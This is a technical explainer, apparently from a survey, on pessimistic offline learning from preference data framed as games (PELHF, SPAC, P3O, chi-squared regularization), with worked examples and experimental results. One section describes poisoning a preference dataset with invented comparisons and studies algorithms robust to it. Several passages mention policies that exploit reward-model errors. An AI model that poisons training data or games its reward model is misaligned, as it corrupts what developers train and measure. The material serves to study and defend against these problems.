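The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all opponents π′ and all candidates P, of

(the average of P(π\*, π′) − P̂(π\*, π′) over prompts)² / (the average of (P(a, b) − P̂(a, b))² over prompts and pairs in the data).

Like the D² divergence, C compares disagreement on the matchups that matter with disagreement on the data. The payoffs are win probabilities, so a shortfall of 0.05 means five percentage points, apart from KL penalties.

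The bound does not depend on η, and the size of the class matters little. A trillion candidates instead of a million would require only 1.8 times as much data. But guaranteeing a small shortfall still takes a lot of data. With C = 2, the 20,001 comparisons in the example guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.23. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes four times as much data, so a guarantee of 0.05 would take about 430,000 comparisons.

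### Which errors pessimism removes

The proof shows why the data need to cover the equilibrium policy but not the policy that the algorithm outputs. Write J for the true payoff and J_low for the lowest payoff under any function in the version space. Let π̂ be the output policy and w its strongest opponent in the true game. Let q\* and q̂ be the opponents that make J_low smallest against π\* and π̂. The shortfall J(π\*, π\*) − J(π̂, w) is then the sum of five differences:

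| Difference | Why it is at most 0 |
|---|---|
| J(π\*, π\*) − J(π\*, q\*) | at equilibrium, no opponent does better against π\* than π\* itself |
| J(π\*, q\*) − J_low(π\*, q\*) | it can be positive |
| J_low(π\*, q\*) − J_low(π̂, q̂) | π̂ has the highest score of all policies |
| J_low(π̂, q̂) − J_low(π̂, w) | q̂ is the worst opponent for π̂ under J_low |
| J_low(π̂, w) − J(π̂, w) | the version space contains the true function, so the lowest plausible payoff can't exceed the true one |

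The only remaining error is how much the learner underestimates the equilibrium policy's win rate against its worst plausible opponent. The true preference function and the one that produces J_low are both in the version space, so both are close to P̂ on the data. The coefficient C uses this closeness to bound the difference between them on this matchup. In the example, the remaining error is S's true win rate against T minus its lowest plausible win rate, 0.5 − 0.454 = 0.046.

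The same argument fails for the plug-in method because of the last row. When P̂ replaces the worst plausible function, that row becomes the amount by which the learner overrates its own policy against that policy's strongest opponent. For T against U, this is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since the learner's choice of policy isn't known in advance, keeping this error small would generally require data on every policy.

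The last row also depends on realizability. If the true preference function isn't in the class, the version space can't contain it, and the learner may still overrate its policy.

Ye and colleagues later refine the bound. The data don't have to cover π\* against q\* if they cover it against another opponent that looks almost as strong. The bound then uses the coverage of that opponent and adds the difference in J_low between the two. This can help when several opponents are about equally strong, but probably not when an important response is missing from the data, because the version space then contains preference functions under which that response is extremely strong. In the first world of the two-world example, the worst plausible opponent for the policy that always answers a is c, which never appears in the data. Switching to b, which does appear, adds 0.5 to the bound, and more data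 can't reduce that term. This agrees with the impossibility theorem for data that cover only the winner.

### Error bars in place of a version space

Instead of searching a version space, a learner can subtract an error bar from P̂. In offline learning this penalty is confusingly called a bonus, a name it inherited from methods that add it to encourage exploration. Ye and colleagues subtract β · Γ(π, π′) from the learner's estimated win rate on each prompt, where Γ(π, π′) is the largest value over all candidates P of

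|P(π, π′) − P̂(π, π′)| / √(log(|𝒫|/δ) + the sum of (P − P̂)² over the data).

In the example, the penalty is about 6 percentage points for S against T and more than 100 for T against U. The learner then solves a single game with the reduced win rates.

The bound for this variant has the same form, with one extra term:

4β√(C̃/n) − (1/η) KL(π\*‖π̂).

The shortfall can't be negative, so rearranging this gives KL(π\*‖π̂) ≤ 4ηβ√(C̃/n). With enough data, the learned policy is therefore close to the equilibrium policy and nearly matches its payoff, though the bound on the distance weakens as η grows.

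The bonus method's coverage coefficient, C̃, is at least as large as the version space's coefficient, C, because each prompt has its own error bar and errors on different prompts can't cancel. Ye and colleagues prefer the version space for general use because it doesn't need an error bar for each prompt, but they think the bonus may be easier to approximate in practice. A developer might train several preference models and penalize matchups where their predictions differ.

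Cancellation among estimation errors matters more in games than in ordinary offline learning, because equilibrium policies often mix many responses. Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, illustrate this with an average of unknown quantities. Suppose a learner has 100 observations of each of 100 quantities. Subtracting an error bar from every quantity lowers the average by roughly 1/√100 = 0.1, but estimating the average directly from all 10,000 observations requires an error bar of only about 0.01.

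A *strategy-wise* bonus follows the second approach and attaches one error bar to a whole strategy instead of one to each pair of moves. In two-player zero-sum games, the data requirement then grows with the sum of the players' numbers of moves, not with their product as in Cui and Du's earlier algorithm. If each player has 1,000 moves, the factor falls from a million to 2,000. If the learner only considers a fixed set of strategies, the factor becomes the logarithm of the size of that set. The strategy-wise bonus is also convex, so there is always a worst-case opponent that makes the same move every time, and standard convex optimization can solve the game.

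For games with more players, or without strictly opposed interests, Cui and Du minimize a pessimistic estimate of the Nash gap, which extends the duality gap to any number of players. For each player, they subtract the lowest plausible payoff from keeping the current policy from the highest plausible payoff from deviating. With high probability, the sum of these differences over players is at least the true gap. Under unilateral coverage, this sum is small at the equilibrium, so the policies that minimize it also have a small true gap. The saving is larger with more players. For ten players with ten moves each, the numbers of moves add up to 100 but multiply to 10 billion.

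In a preference game where both players use the same policy, minimizing this estimate is equivalent to maximizing PELHF's score. Every candidate function gives a policy exactly a 50% chance of winning against itself, so the only uncertainty is how well a deviating opponent could do. The estimated gap is therefore twice the difference between 1/2 and the policy's score.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues analyze a version of this method for games with several agents. Their algorithm calculates the two payoffs in the estimate from the highest and lowest rewards in a confidence region around each player's Bradley–Terry fit.

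### Tampered data

Pessimism protects against missing labels but not against false ones. Preferences are easiest to fake for pairs with few genuine comparisons. Suppose an attacker replaces 1% of the records in the S/T/U example with 200 invented comparisons in which T beats U. The version space now excludes the possibility that T often loses to U. PELHF would then answer T about 56% of the time and S the rest, and this policy loses to U about 65% of the time in the true game.

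*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can change any fraction ε < 1/2 of it. Its algorithms estimate each player's reward with trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the records that fit worst. They then compute payoffs with methods that tolerate outliers and look for the policies with the smallest estimated Nash gap.

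When the data cover every direction in which rewards can vary, the part of the gap caused by tampering is nearly proportional to ε. Under unilateral coverage, it is proportional to √ε. If the attacker changes 1% of the records, ε is 0.01 but √ε is 0.1, so the damage can be much greater, though the bounds have other factors. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this damage if the attacker keeps changing the same fraction. Nika and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether weaker coverage makes the √ε unavoidable, because existing lower bounds assume full coverage.

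Under unilateral coverage, the algorithm finds the worst plausible rewards by repeatedly adjusting them, within the limits set by the data, to increase the Nash gap. It then has to check every possible combination of policies, which is infeasible in all but tiny games. A faster version finds only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal and no player would gain by committing in advance to ignore it. This version's running time is only slightly worse than polynomial in the size of the dataset and the number of features describing the game.

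This relaxation should matter little for a preference game, because when two players have strictly opposed interests, each player's marginal strategy in such an equilibrium is a Nash strategy. But the results assume Bradley–Terry preferences and payoffs that are linear in known features, so they give no guarantee for a neural preference model with cyclic preferences.

### From proof to computation

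PELHF would be very hard to run on a language model. For each policy the learner considers, the algorithm has to find the worst opponent and the worst preference function that still fits the data. The opponent is another language model, and the preference function is usually a large network too, so one small change to the policy could require retraining two other models. Pessimism also makes the learner's game asymmetric by lowering the learner's win rates and raising the opponent's, so a single policy playing against itself can no longer stand in for both players.

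Ye and colleagues didn't test PELHF. Their practical algorithm is for the online setting, where the learner can get new labels, and the offline methods in their experiments were baselines without this kind of pessimism.

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, offer a form of pessimism that does run on language models. Their method, SPAC, is a contest between a learner, which chooses a policy, and a critic, which chooses a reward function f. The critic minimizes

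(the average of f(y) − f(y′)) + λ · (the average error of f on the preference labels),

where y is a new response from the learner and y′ is a response from the dataset. The critic thus looks for a reward function that makes the learner look bad compared with the data while still explaining the labels. The weight λ does the job of the version space's threshold: a large λ keeps the critic close to the best fit. The critic also doesn't need an error bar for every response. It only has to avoid overestimating the learner's average reward.

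The learner then shifts its policy toward responses with high f by mirror descent, π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(f(y)/s), where s controls the step size. Ji and colleagues turn this equation around. Apart from a constant for each prompt,

f(y) = s · log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)),

so the new policy already contains the reward function. Substituting this into the critic's objective gives a loss for the policy alone. Write g(y) for s · log(π(y)/π_t(y)), y⁺ for the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the one the rater rejected. Each round then minimizes

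average of [g(y) − g(y′)] − λ · average of log σ(g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)).

The constants cancel because only differences appear. The part with λ makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The other part makes the model's own responses less likely relative to those in the dataset, which discourages the model from favoring responses that nobody has rated.

Two existing methods are special cases of SPAC. If λ is very large and there is only one round, SPAC becomes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If λ is 0, it becomes self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which teaches a model to imitate given responses.

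Ji and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used about 60,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. They ran SPAC and SPIN for three rounds and averaged the scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAC | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |
| SPIN | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 |

The starting model scored 60.10, and DPO reached 61.95 after two passes through the whole dataset. On grade-school mathematics, which the comparisons didn't include, DPO lowered the score from 39.65 to 36.01, while SPAC raised it to 40.86. Ji and colleagues suggest that pessimism limits overfitting and so reduces forgetting.

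That may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of pessimism from other differences. SPAC generated new responses in every round, while DPO didn't, and all the runs used the same random seed. In the theory, λ grows with √n, but this made training unstable, so the experiments used a modified pessimistic term in the loss and set λ to 1. The tests also don't measure whether people prefer the model's answers, or whether some opponent could beat it.

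Ji and colleagues prove that SPAC needs only single-policy coverage, but their theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels and compares the learned policy with the one that has the highest true reward. The same guarantee would be impossible for general preferences. The "self-play" in SPAC's name is between the learner and its critic, and no second policy answers the prompts. Even under the theorem's assumptions, the error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward and is about 150 if rewards can range from −5 to 5.

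The step that makes SPAC practical also limits it to reward-based preferences, because g(y) is a single number for each response and differences in g can never form a cycle. A critic for general preferences would have to score pairs of responses, and the learner would again need an opponent.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage*, keep an explicit opponent. They study games such as auctions, where each player may have private information. For small games, their algorithm subtracts an error bar from each estimated payoff and solves the resulting game exactly by linear programming. For larger games, it uses T rounds of mirror descent instead, and the learner's shortfall against its strongest opponent shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√T. The algorithm learns from observed payoffs, and a preference label can serve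 as a payoff because it is a 0 or 1 with expected value P(a, b). The approach could therefore extend to preference games, where neither player has private information, but a developer would have to train an opponent and a pessimistic critic alongside the language model.

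## The case for competing only with policies the data cover

PELHF trains the learner to compete with every possible opponent, including opponents whose responses never appear in the data. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) argue against this because it can make the learner give responses that nobody has rated. They propose that the learner compete only with policies whose responses the data cover, and they develop an algorithm that can train a language model this way.

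### How pessimism can favor an unseen response

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3, and there are no KL terms. The data establish with certainty that people always prefer y1 to y2. No record contains y3, so as far as the learner knows, y3 could win or lose every comparison with the other two. The pessimistic policy answers y1 half the time and y3 half the time, even though y1 is the obvious choice.

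To see why, let a policy give the three responses with probabilities π1, π2 and π3. Its score is its lowest plausible win rate against any opponent, and two opponents limit that score:

- If the opponent always answers y1, and y1 always beats y3, the policy can win only when it also answers y1. It then wins half the time, so its win rate is 0.5 π1.
- If the opponent always answers y3, and y3 beats both other responses, the policy can win only when it also answers y3. Its win rate is 0.5 π3.

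Since π1 and π3 add up to at most 1, the smaller of them is at most 1/2, and no policy can score above 0.25. The policy (1/2, 0, 1/2) achieves this score. It wins at least 25% of the time against y1 or y3 and 50% against y2, and its win rate against a mix of responses is a weighted average of these rates, so it is still at least 25%. No other policy scores 0.25, because that requires π1 and π3 to both be at least 1/2.

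The table shows the lowest plausible win rates of three policies:

| Policy | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always y1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| y1 and y3, half each | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| always y3 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The mixture avoids the 0% in the first row, but it does poorly if y3 is a bad response. If y1 always beats y3, a policy that always answers y1 beats the mixture 75% of the time. More unseen responses make this worse. With nine of them, far fewer than a language model has, the pessimistic policy gives y1 and each unseen response 10% of the time. If all nine always lose to y1, a policy that always answers y1 beats the pessimistic policy 95% of the time.

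The lack of KL terms matters here, though. Suppose the reference policy gives y3 once in a million responses. If the payoffs are win probabilities and η is 10, an opponent's best response can give y3 at most about 2% of the time, so the learner has little reason to prepare for it. At η = 20, the opponent could give y3 almost every time. Zhang and colleagues also prove guarantees for KL-regularized games without pessimism. The objection is therefore strongest when the KL penalty is weak or the reference policy often gives responses that the data lack.

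### Why pessimism about rewards is different

In reward-based learning, a pessimistic learner would choose y1, because y3's reward might be very low. In a game, the same uncertainty makes y3 risky for the learner to play, but also dangerous when the opponent plays it, because only y3 itself is certain not to lose to y3.

The problem can arise even without the cyclic preferences to which Gupta and colleagues attribute it. Suppose every response has a scalar reward, y1's reward is far above y2's, and y3's could be anything. Then y3 might beat y1 almost always or almost never, and the pessimistic policy again puts close to half its probability on each of y1 and y3. The important difference is that PELHF evaluates a policy against its strongest opponent, whereas the reward-based method uses only the policy's own reward.

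Ordinary offline learning has a similar split. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example in which maximizing the lowest plausible reward and minimizing the largest plausible regret lead to different choices. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. PELHF resembles the second approach because a policy's loss to its strongest opponent is a kind of regret.

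### Restricting the opponent

If the learner can list all the responses, it can solve the problem by restricting the opponent to responses in the data. In the example, the opponent can then answer only y1 or y2. Always answering y1 scores 0.5, and every other policy scores less. The learner may still answer y3, but it has no reason to, because y3 might lose to y1 and the learner no longer needs it to counter an opponent who answers y3.

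A language model's responses are too many to list, so Gupta and colleagues define a *covered policy set*. It contains policies for which, given any two policies π and π′ in the set and any two preference functions P₁ and P₂ in the version space,

the average of (P₁(a, b) − P₂(a, b))² with a from π and b from π′ ≤ C · the average of (P₁(a, b) − P₂(a, b))² with a and b both from the data policy.

If two preference functions nearly agree on the data, they must also nearly agree on every comparison between covered policies. The constant C, which is at least 1, sets how strict this requirement is, and the data policy always meets it.

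A policy also meets the general condition if it gives no response more than √C times as often as the data policy does. For example, if C = 16 and the data policy gives four responses with frequencies 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, a policy within this limit can give the rarest response at most 4% of the time and the third at most 76% of the time. It can give either of the first two every time. The general condition can admit other policies too, because preference models can generalize from one pair of responses to another.

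The general definition has a small gap. It constrains pairs of policies, so more than one set can satisfy it. Suppose the data policy gives three responses with probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%, any preferences are possible, and C is 10. The data cover contests between the first response and either of the others, but not between the second and the third. A covered set can therefore include the policy that always gives the second response or the one that always gives the third, but not both. The rule based on √C avoids this ambiguity.

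The *restricted pessimistic Nash policy* is the policy with the highest score when the opponent, but not necessarily the policy itself, must come from the covered set. As in PELHF, the score uses the worst plausible preference function and includes the KL terms.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls unilateral coverage a circular assumption, because one would have to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. Competing only with covered policies avoids this problem, since the covered set depends on the data policy and the version space, not on the equilibrium. But the learner must choose C before training, and a larger C includes more opponents while weakening the guarantee against all of them.

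### The guarantee and its proof

Let ε be the largest average difference |P₁(a, b) − P₂(a, b)| between any two functions in the version space, over independent pairs of responses from the data policy. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the version space contains the true preference function, the restricted pessimistic Nash policy has a true win rate of at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε)

against every policy in the covered set. With enough data, it nearly ties or beats all of them, including the model that produced the data.

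The proof compares the learned policy with w, the von Neumann winner of the true game when both players must use covered policies. Such a winner exists because a mixture of covered policies is also covered.

1. The learned policy's true win rate against any covered opponent is at least its score, because the true preference function is one of the plausible ones.
2. Its score is at least as high as w's, because it has the highest score of all policies.
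3. Under the true preferences, w wins at least half the time against every covered opponent. Its score can be below 1/2 only because some other plausible function gives it a lower win rate in one of these contests.
4. Both players in that contest are covered. The definition of coverage therefore limits the difference between the two functions to √C times their root-mean-square difference on the data.

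Step 4 already gives a useful bound, but Gupta and colleagues convert it into a considerably weaker one that uses ε. Suppose all plausible functions are within one percentage point of each other on every pair in the data, some differ by exactly that much, and C is 4. Then ε is 0.01, and the stated guarantee is a win rate of only 10%. The root-mean-square difference is also 0.01, so step 4 guarantees 48%. With a version space like PELHF's, the shortfall in step 4 shrinks like 1/√n, while the shortfall in the bound that uses ε shrinks only like 1/n^(1/4).

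The proof also leaves out the KL terms in the policy's definition. The same argument works with them, but they can lower the guaranteed win rate against an opponent π by up to (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref). This loss is small if the penalty is weak or the opponent stays close to the reference.

### What the restriction gives up

The theorem gives no guarantee against opponents outside the covered set. In the y1/y2/y3 example, always answering y1 is the restricted solution even if y3 beats y1 every time. The impossibility result for data that cover only the winner also still applies to the method. In the two-world example, where a and b tie and the data never contain c, every mixture of a and b is equally good against covered opponents, so the learner might always answer a. That policy is a winner in world 1 but always loses to c in world 2.

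How much this loss matters depends on the purpose of the game. A developer who wants a better assistant than the current one may not care whether some strange, unrated response would beat the new one. A policy that ties only with covered opponents isn't enough if the aim is a true von Neumann winner, but that aim may be out of reach anyway. According to *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), no algorithm can closely approximate the equilibrium when the reference policy that supplies the samples covers the possible responses poorly.

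Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) relax unilateral coverage less drastically in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*. They keep all opponents but don't require the data to cover them equally well. Their bound requires good coverage of the equilibrium and of the deviation that looks best under the most favorable plausible payoffs. If the data cover that deviation poorly, a better-covered one can replace it in the bound, as in Ye and colleagues' refined bound for PELHF.

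Competing only with policies the data cover can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In the paper's example, each player has three moves, and any deviation from equilibrium lowers the deviating player's payoff by 0.25. Suppose half the records contain the equilibrium moves, but only one in a thousand contains any particular deviation. To get within 0.05 of equilibrium, the bound based on unilateral coverage requires about 400,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The adaptive bound requires about 1,000, because the learner needs only a few records of each deviation to tell that it is a bad move and doesn't have to know exactly how bad.

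This relaxation doesn't help with y3, however, because the unseen response might be far stronger than any response in the data, which is also why Ye and colleagues' refinement doesn't help in the two-world example. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the relaxation gives no useful guarantee here.

Another approach treats coverage as a preference when choosing among solutions. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that no dataset can cover a policy and all deviations from it in a large game. Among policies that seem hard to exploit, its method favors those for which the data make this more certain.

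### Deriving P3O

The covered set is no easier to compute with than PELHF's version space, so Gupta and colleagues use a series of approximations to derive an algorithm called Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O).

They first replace the hard limit on the opponent with a KL penalty. The payoff becomes

P(π, π′) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) + ((1 − α)/η) KL(π′‖π_ref) + (α/η) KL(π′‖π_data),

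where π_data is the data policy. The learner chooses π to make this large, while the opponent π′ and the plausible preference function P make it small. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the step size in mirror descent. At α = 0, the opponent pays only for leaving the reference policy, as in PELHF. A larger α ties it more closely to the data policy.

The opponent's two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty for leaving the blend

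m(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − α) · π_data(y)^α.

The opponent's best response then has a softmax formula:

π′(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(−η P(π, y)).

It favors responses against which the learner has a low win rate. If α is above 0 and the data policy never gives y3, then m(y3) is 0 and the opponent can't use y3 at all. Substituting the formula into the payoff removes the opponent and leaves

−(1/η) log(the average of exp(−η P(π, y)) over y from m) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref).

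The first term is a soft minimum of the learner's win rates. Suppose the learner always answers y1, and m answers y1 half the time and y2 the other half. The learner's win rate is 0.5 against y1 and 1 against y2. The soft minimum is then 0.72 at η = 1 and 0.57 at η = 10, and it approaches the true minimum, 0.5, as η grows.

This expression is awkward for training, because the logarithm of an average over a small batch of responses is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the full average. Gupta and colleagues avoid this with a variational bound. For any opponent π′, the soft minimum is at most

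P(π, π′) + (1/η) KL(π′‖m).

They derive this from Jensen's inequality. More simply, the soft minimum is the lowest value any opponent can achieve, so it can't exceed the value for a particular opponent. The bound is exact if that opponent is the best response. If the opponent stays fixed during an update, the KL term is constant and can be dropped.

P3O's fixed opponent is a moving average of the learner's own past policies, blended with the data policy:

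π̄_{t+1} = γ π_t + (1 − γ) π̄_t, and π′(y) ∝ π̄_t(y)^(1 − α) · π_data(y)^α.

In the experiments γ was 0.0025, so the average mostly reflects the last several hundred updates. The aim is to imitate self-play.

The last approximation replaces the version space with another penalty. P3O starts with the best-fitting preference model P̂, keeps a fixed copy of it and trains a second copy, P, against the learner. The resulting objective is

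P(π, π′) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) + λ · (the average KL divergence of P from P̂ on pairs of responses from the data policy).

Each update takes a gradient step on the policy to raise this objective and one on the preference model to lower it. The penalty falls mainly on changes to predictions about responses like those in the data, so the preference model can lower the learner's win rate with little penalty by changing its predictions about unfamiliar responses. As in SPAC, λ replaces the version space's threshold.

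Unlike PELHF, this procedure only has to train two networks together and keep a moving average of one of them.

### How far P3O departs from the theory

The goal is to maximize the learner's soft minimum, but P3O maximizes a variational upper bound on it. Raising that bound need not raise the soft minimum, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems aren't equivalent.

The A/B/C cycle shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are no KL terms, the preferences are known, and the learner and its moving average both always answer C. Switching to B raises the learner's win rate against the moving average from 50% to 60%, but lowers its worst win rate from 40% to 30%, because A beats B more often than B beats C. The moving average will eventually include B, which makes A more attractive, so later updates may correct the mistake. Gupta and colleagues don't prove that this process converges.

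P3O resisted overoptimization in the language-model experiments, but those runs set α to 0, which removes the restriction the theory depends on. Without the approximations, the objective at α = 0 is the unrestricted pessimistic objective whose flaw the y1/y2/y3 example illustrates. Gupta and colleagues explain that α made no difference in these experiments because the reference and data policies were similar.

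That explanation fits the exact objective better than the algorithm they ran. When the two policies are the same, the blend m doesn't depend on α. But P3O's opponent blends the data policy with a moving average of the learner, so α matters as soon as that average moves away from the reference. The average could move far because the runs used a KL weight of 10⁻⁵, or η = 100,000. At that weight, a KL divergence of 100 from the reference lowers the objective by as much as losing a tenth of a percentage point in win rate. The researchers also tried values of α up to 0.5 and chose 0 for the final runs.

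P3O may restrict the opponent in another way. The opponent can give only responses that the learner has been likely to give, and the adversarial preference model discourages the learner from moving toward unfamiliar ones. Neither player is then likely to find a response like y3. This could work well in practice, but the theorem about covered policies wouldn't explain why.

Setting α above 0 also requires the developer to know how likely the data policy was to give each response, which is difficult if the responses came from several models or from people. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training several policies on separate parts of the dataset with a method like DPO, then combining them in a way that favors responses on which all of them agree. For problems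 with a finite list of responses, they prove a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage.

### The reward-based version

Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO) is P3O with a Bradley–Terry model in place of the general preference model. The learner still plays against its moving average, but the adversary now adjusts a reward function r. The learner's response y beats y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). A penalty keeps the win rates that r implies close to those of the best-fitting reward model on pairs from the data policy.

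If the payoff were the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, it would be r(y) − r(y′). Gupta and colleagues note that PRPO would then closely match earlier pessimistic reward methods, although these often use a fixed opponent. SPAC's critic has nearly the same objective, with responses from the dataset as the opponent. The choice of payoff affects how much the learner can gain from extreme rewards. Increasing the learner's reward lead from 5 to 10 doubles the log-odds but raises the win probability only from 99.3% to almost 100%.

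PRPO and P3O rely mainly on the adversary for what developers usually use the KL penalty to do. Gupta and colleagues call KL regularization a blunt tool because it measures how far a policy has moved, not how well the data support the move. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by making the reward model pessimistic before training the policy. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on the ordinary reward model learned to exploit its errors, while those trained on the pessimistic one could move far from the reference and still be good.

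### An experiment with three responses

Gupta and colleagues tested the restricted objective directly in a game small enough for an exhaustive search. They fixed the true preferences among y1, y2 and y3 and varied the probability that the data policy gives y3 from 0 to 0.2, with the rest split evenly between y1 and y2. Each dataset had 500 labeled pairs. When the probability of y3 is 1%, about five pairs compare y3 with y1 and about five compare it with y2. At 20%, there are about 80 of each.

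The version space contained every preference function whose win rates were within a certain number of standard deviations of the observed frequencies. The researchers chose the smallest number that included the true function, which a real learner couldn't do. They searched a grid of policies, opponents and preference functions for the solution to the soft-minimum objective, with a uniform reference policy. They compared the objective with α = 0.1, the same objective with α = 0, and the equilibrium of the best-fitting preferences without pessimism. They scored each policy by its lowest true win rate against any covered response, averaged over ten runs.

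In the main test, y3 was a weak response that the true equilibrium gives only 10% of the time. The restricted version did consistently well, and its advantage was clearest when y3 was very rare in the data. In other tests, y3 was a strong response, and the method without pessimism could do better because even a little data may be enough to show that y3 is good. Gupta and colleagues recommend α = 0.1 as a safe default because a developer won't know which case applies.

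The scoring method makes this less persuasive. They counted a response as covered only if its probability was at least 5%, so at the lowest sampling rates a policy lost nothing if y3 could beat it. The restricted objective is designed to ignore y3 in the same way. This is the right measure for a developer who cares only about covered opponents, but it can't show whether the restriction leaves a policy vulnerable to uncovered ones.

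The effect of the penalty with α = 0.1 also changes abruptly when the data policy's probability of y3 reaches zero. If the data policy never gives y3, the blend m excludes it. If the data policy gives y3 1% of the time, m gives it about 25% of the time, compared with 33% when there is no restriction. At 0.1%, m still gives it about 21% of the time. A language model gives almost every response some small probability, so a restriction this mild would exclude almost nothing. A larger α would exclude more, but it would also hold the opponent closer to the data policy on responses that the data cover well.

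## The case for chi-squared regularization

P3O needs an adversarial preference model because its KL penalty does not reliably reflect how wrong the learned preferences might be. Huang and colleagues instead add the chi-squared divergence to the penalty. This divergence grows as fast as the estimation error can grow, so the learner needs no adversary, version space or error bars. In their setting, π_ref is both the reference policy and the policy that generated the responses in the data.

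### How errors carry over to a new policy

Take a single prompt. Let e(a) be the error in the estimated margin of response a against some fixed opponent, and let ε be the root-mean-square of that error over responses from π_ref. A learned policy π gives some responses more often than π_ref does, so its average error can be larger. Reweighting the responses and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

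average of e(a) over π = average of (π(a)/π_ref(a)) · e(a) over π_ref ≤ √A(π) · ε.

Here A(π) is the average of (π(a)/π_ref(a))² over π_ref. It equals the average density ratio over responses drawn from π, which is the gentler of the two coverage measures introduced earlier. The chi-squared divergence is the same quantity on a different scale:

D(π) = (A(π) − 1)/2.

If both players depart from π_ref, the factor becomes √(A(π) · A(π′)). No smaller factor works in general, because errors proportional to the density ratio turn the inequality into an equality.

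KL divergence can't play this role. Compare two policies, each with a KL divergence of about 1.06 from the reference:

- The first narrows its choice to responses that make up 35% of the reference's output and gives each of them 2.9 times as often. A(π) is 2.9, so errors grow by a factor of at most 1.7.
- The second gives one response 10% of the time, although the reference gives it once in a million. A(π) is about 10,000, so errors can grow a hundredfold.

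The second case needs only one bad estimate. If the margin of the rare response is off by 1 and every other estimate is perfect, ε is just 0.001, but the policy's average margin is off by 0.1.

Now suppose the learner maximizes its estimated margin minus β · D(π). This β is the weight of the chi-squared penalty and has nothing to do with the β in PELHF's bound. A larger β means stronger regularization, the reverse of η. Apart from a constant, the most that errors can add to a policy's score, after the penalty, is

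√A(π) · ε − (β/2) · A(π) ≤ ε²/(2β).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy. As a policy strays further, the penalty eventually exceeds anything the policy could gain from errors. At β = 0.01, the penalty on the second policy above would be about 50, compared with a possible gain of 0.1, whereas a KL penalty of the same weight would be about 0.01.

The penalty also lowers the score of each good policy π by (β/2) · A(π). If β is ε/√A(π\*), where π\* is the policy the learner is meant to match, the total shortfall is at most 2√A(π\*) · ε. This is a single-policy guarantee, which usually requires explicit pessimism when preferences come from a reward.

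### An example where KL fails

Huang and colleagues show the difference in a reward-based problem with four responses. The reference policy gives a response with reward 0.5 half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of records, and a worthless response the rest of the time. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which.

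With n = 1,000, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response. The labels then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may guess wrong. At β = 0.05, a KL-regularized policy that guesses wrong gives the bad rare response 96% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.02. With chi-squared added to the KL penalty at the same weight, the policy gives that response 0.5% of the time and earns 0.497, nearly as much as always giving the decent response.

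A stronger KL penalty helps, but it makes the policy give the worthless response too often. Even at the best KL weight, the policy falls about 0.03 short of the decent response, compared with about 0.003 under the mixed penalty. In a version with two prompts, the shortfall can be at least of order 1/log n for every KL weight, while the shortfall under the chi-squared method shrinks like 1/√n.

This example measures success by true reward alone. The argument against KL would be weaker for a developer who also wants the policy to stay close to the reference for its own sake, because that developer would compare both policies with a different ideal.

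### Iterative χPO

For general preferences, Huang and colleagues combine the penalty with self-play. Their algorithm, Iterative χPO, first fits a preference model by least squares. It chooses ℓ̂ as the candidate margin function ℓ that minimizes the sum of (ℓ(winner, loser) − 1)² over the records. Swapping the responses changes the sign of ℓ, so records in which a beats b move the fitted ℓ(a, b) toward 1, and records in which b beats a move it toward −1. If a beats b in 70% of their comparisons, the best fit is ℓ(a, b) = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the difference between their win rates.

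The learner then draws m pairs of responses from π_ref. These pairs need no human labels. Starting from π₁ = π_ref, it repeats three steps for T rounds:

1. For each prompt, draw one response b_t from the current policy π_t.
2. Define the round's reward as r_t(a) = ℓ̂(a, b_t), the estimated margin of a against that response.
3. Fit the next policy by regression, so that differences in its *implicit reward* match differences in r_t on the unlabeled pairs.

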